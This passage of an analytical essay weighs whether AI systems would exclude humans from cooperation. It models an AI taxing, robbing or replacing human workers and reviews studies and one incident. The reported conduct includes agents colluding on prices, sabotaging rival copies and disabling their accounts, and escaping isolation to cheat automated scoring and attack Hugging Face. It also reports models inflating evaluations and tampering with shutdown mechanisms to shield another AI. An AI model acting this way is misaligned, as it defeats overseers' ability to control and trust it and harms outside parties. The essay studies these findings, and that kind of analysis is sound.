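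**A monopolist's interest in future output.** Trapped humans can still stop producing. If the AI takes everything, they have little reason to make much zinc again, so the AI's later income still falls to s, but for a different reason. The condition for restraint is the same, and a patient enough AI will "tax" humans rather than rob them. Thompson expects an AI to be very patient, because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. It might also limit in advance how much it can take, to encourage people to invest, as some rulers have done.

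**Payment in advance.** Finally, Thompson considers an AI that gets only one opportunity to take from humans, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. Humans respond by producing only enough for themselves, which leaves little worth stealing. The AI can ignore them and get I by doing something else. Or it can pay for zinc first and receive it later, which is worth βE, where E is the value of the trade and β is the weight it gives to the later delivery. It pays if

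β ≥ I/E.

If I = 4 and E = 6, the AI pays when β is at least two thirds.

Thompson calls this the bleakest scenario, yet humans get their highest payoff in the model if the AI pays them. This is partly because the model limits what the AI can do. The AI can't take back its payment after the humans receive it, or force them to work by threatening something worse than subsistence. It also gets less from robbing people who live at subsistence than from ignoring them. That last assumption fails if the AI wants their land or energy as well as their zinc.

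### What if the AI can replace human workers?

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when the AI is impatient and humans can neither impose sanctions nor leave. But an AI's patience protects humans only while the AI can't get more from their resources without them.

Suppose the AI can take everything and spend 20 on machines that use the same land and energy to produce 8 for it in every later round. It then gets 10 − 20 = −10 in the first round. The table compares this plan with the other two.

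| Discount factor | Tax humans (6 a round) | Steal everything (10, then 2) | Steal and replace (−10, then 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 7.5 | 10.5 | −8 |
| 0.8 | 30 | 18 | 22 |
| 0.95 | 120 | 48 | 142 |

With these numbers, the best plan for an impatient AI is to rob humans, for a moderately patient one to tax them, and for a very patient one (δ above about 0.89) to replace them. Thompson counts on a long lifespan to make an AI restrained, but it would also make the AI willing to invest in machines to replace humans.

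Thompson answers in a footnote that even if an AI were better than humans at making zinc, it might have more valuable uses for its computing power, such as engineering problems only it could solve. Humans would then have a comparative advantage in zinc, meaning they would give up less than the AI by making it. This is a sound reason for trade when both parties' capacities are fixed, but an AI could build more computers and run more copies of itself, so it wouldn't have to give up engineering to make zinc.

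Humans also use resources. Horses could still pull carts after engines became cheap, but many owners stopped keeping them once their work was worth less than the cost of their feed and stabling. An AI would have the same reason to stop supporting human workers if machines could produce more with the same land and energy. Comparative advantage determines which work humans would do if the AI kept supporting them, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI would do so.

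Survival under taxation is a low standard of protection. If the AI could take 9 instead of 6 without reducing later output, the condition would hold at any δ above 0.125. The condition is therefore easiest to satisfy when the AI leaves humans very little. The AI also has a reason to keep only people who produce more than they use, so the vulnerability objection applies again to anyone too ill or old to work. Thompson acknowledges that his reasoning also covers slavery, and suggests that a patient owner would provide healthcare and education where these raised output.

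### Collusion among present-day agents

Current AI agents can't take whatever they like from humanity, so experiments can't test these models directly, but they can show whether agents readily form norms that benefit themselves at someone else's expense. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports several such experiments.

In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods in a simulated market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. With no direct channel, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching the public listings.

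These sellers had a cooperation norm that excluded the buyers, as did the pricing algorithms described earlier. The result supports the claim that AI agents can coordinate quickly and with little communication. It is weaker evidence that AI agents would exclude humans in particular, because an AI buyer would have faced the same prices and human sellers fix prices too.

Anthropic also gave three copies of a model conflicting instructions to rewrite the same software, each in a different programming language. The copies didn't know about each other at first. They soon began sabotaging each other, and some disabled the others' accounts. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of 120 runs ended in a truce, although the agents often locked each other out first. In most runs with two older models, the conflict ended by force or didn't end.

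In many runs, the agents that reached a truce apologised, cleaned up and asked a person to intervene. In several runs with Mythos 5, they instead held a contest to see which language performed best, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for. The contest was a fair way to settle the agents' dispute, but the losing agents' users had no say in it.

*Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) tested whether agents would accept a secret advantage by offering twelve models two tools for collusion in a bluffing game and a game about managing a shared resource. Even when the offer described the tools as unfair, ten of the models accepted both at least 98% of the time, and many acknowledged the unfairness as they did so. Accepting a tool doesn't mean an agent will use it. The other players were also AI agents, so the results are evidence about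 unfairness to outsiders in general rather than to humans in particular.

Collusion could affect humans more directly by weakening their ability to impose sanctions. Some safety methods use one AI to monitor another, and these methods fail if the two cooperate against the people in charge. In Thompson's terms, detecting and punishing a theft would then take humans more effort, so they would leave more thefts unpunished. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes the resulting difficulty for developers, who want agents to cooperate without colluding.

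### Agents that gave up their own task

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer security tasks found a way to communicate, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Around 1,200 agents used an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two staff members from the evaluation organisation METR and a researcher from Redwood Research examined the agents' records in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

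Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended, and they worked together to find a way to cheat the automated scoring. Some ran experiments that could end their own chances of success but would give the others useful information. One agent, which still had most of its budget, hesitated to end its run for the group, but others persuaded it. The investigators saw little sign of agents benefiting from the group's work without contributing.

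These sacrifices were often smaller than they sound. Some agents believed they had already disqualified themselves, and the one with a large budget reasoned that its prospects were "maybe already near zero". Another agent withdrew its experiment minutes before finishing, because the risk to its own task was greater than the likely benefit to the others. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack at its peak found that 97 wanted information about the scoring and 21 mentioned helping peers, strengthening the group or returning favours.

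The agents followed norms with each other that they didn't follow with outsiders. They respected each other's claims to shared resources, announced plans so that others could object, and sometimes waited for permission. Many acknowledged that they weren't allowed to attack Hugging Face, but this rarely stopped them. An automated search of the records found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried to.

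In at least one exception, an agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to data, but dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would manipulate a real person. A group norm thus protected someone outside the group who had no power over it.

The incident is the closest real case to the exclusion argument, but it differs in two ways. The agents came from a small number of OpenAI models and had almost the same goal, so they had much less to disagree about than the rival AIs in the argument. The outsider, Hugging Face, also had enough power to eventually lock the remaining agents out.

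Whether agents like these would leave humans out in other situations depends on why they helped each other. In i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026), the sociologist Or Rubin suggests three explanations. The agents may have given in to pressure because developers train models to be agreeable, they may have imitated the solidarity in human writing, or their training may have rewarded them for succeeding as a group.

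How agents would treat humans depends on which of these explanations is right. An agreeable model should give in to people as well as to other agents, and a model that imitates human solidarity has many examples of people helping strangers. A model that learned to value its team's success might care only about the team, which may not include any humans. Wijk and colleagues report one researcher's comment that the agents' training had included some collaboration with other agents, so this last explanation is at least plausible.

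### Does similarity make models cooperate?

Agents that reason alike might cooperate because each expects the other to reach the same decision. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* found that models are more likely to cooperate with models they are told are very similar to themselves (Kundu et al., 2026, cited in Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

Similarity doesn't always have this effect. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated prisoner's dilemma and could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Each agent's choice was good evidence of what the others would do, but none seems to have used it to cooperate.

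Cassel and colleagues tested models in seven work settings for "welfare regard", meaning behaviour that appears to show concern for another agent's interests for their own sake. In one setting, Claude Opus 4.8 could give up resources that another agent needed. It did so 51% of the time when the other agent was GPT-5.5 labelled as Opus, but only 15% of the time when it was Opus labelled as GPT. The label had a clear effect, but which model the other agent actually was had no significant effect.

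This is some evidence that models might favour their own kind, but Claude was responding to a name that anyone could fake, which is very different from the mutual inspection in the exclusion argument. Current agents also have trouble telling whether another agent is honest. In a separate Anthropic test, a model had to choose routes using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. As that source became less truthful, Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. Newer models are clearly better at this, but they do it by comparing reports, as a person could.

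The favouritism also didn't unite AIs as a group. Averaged over all the settings, Claude and Gemini showed more regard for models from their own families, while Grok showed less regard for other Grok models. If agents like these formed coalitions, the coalitions might separate one company's models from another's rather than AIs from humans. In Thompson's model, humans could then flee from one coalition to a rival, at least until the rivals made a deal.

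### Do models prefer AI partners to humans?

Cassel and colleagues didn't test how the models treated people in the same situations, so their results can't show a preference for AIs over humans. An older study they cite, *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?* (Xie and colleagues, 2024), did compare the two, using trust games in which one player sends money to another and hopes to get some back. Most of the models sent less to AI partners than to humans. Those models are long out of date, and they may have sent less because they expected less back, rather than because they cared less about the partner.

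More recent evidence points the other way when an AI's survival is at stake. *Peer Preservation* (Cassel et al., 2026) reports that all eight leading models tested acted to protect another AI from being shut down, against the intentions of the people running the system. Some inflated the other model's evaluations or tampered with the shutdown mechanism. This bears directly on the exclusion argument, because the models sided with an AI against humans trying to control it. But a person in the same position would lose much less than the AI appeared to, so the models may have been trying to prevent the greater harm rather than favouring their own kind.

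Some of Claude's behaviour suggests that it doesn't care only about agents that can retaliate. When another agent was struggling, Claude was much more likely to abandon its own task to help if the agent expressed great distress. When Claude designed experiments on other models, it showed more concern for larger ones, with a rank correlation of 0.86 across 66 models. It sometimes said this was because a small model was unlikely to be able to suffer. If Claude treats size as a rough sign of the capacity to suffer, humans might rank high however little power they have, but if it treats size as a sign of capability, humans would rank lower as AIs improved. Cassel and colleagues found that the size of a model predicted Claude's concern better than the model's test scores did. This favours the first, more hopeful interpretation, but only for a model whose concern also changed with a label.
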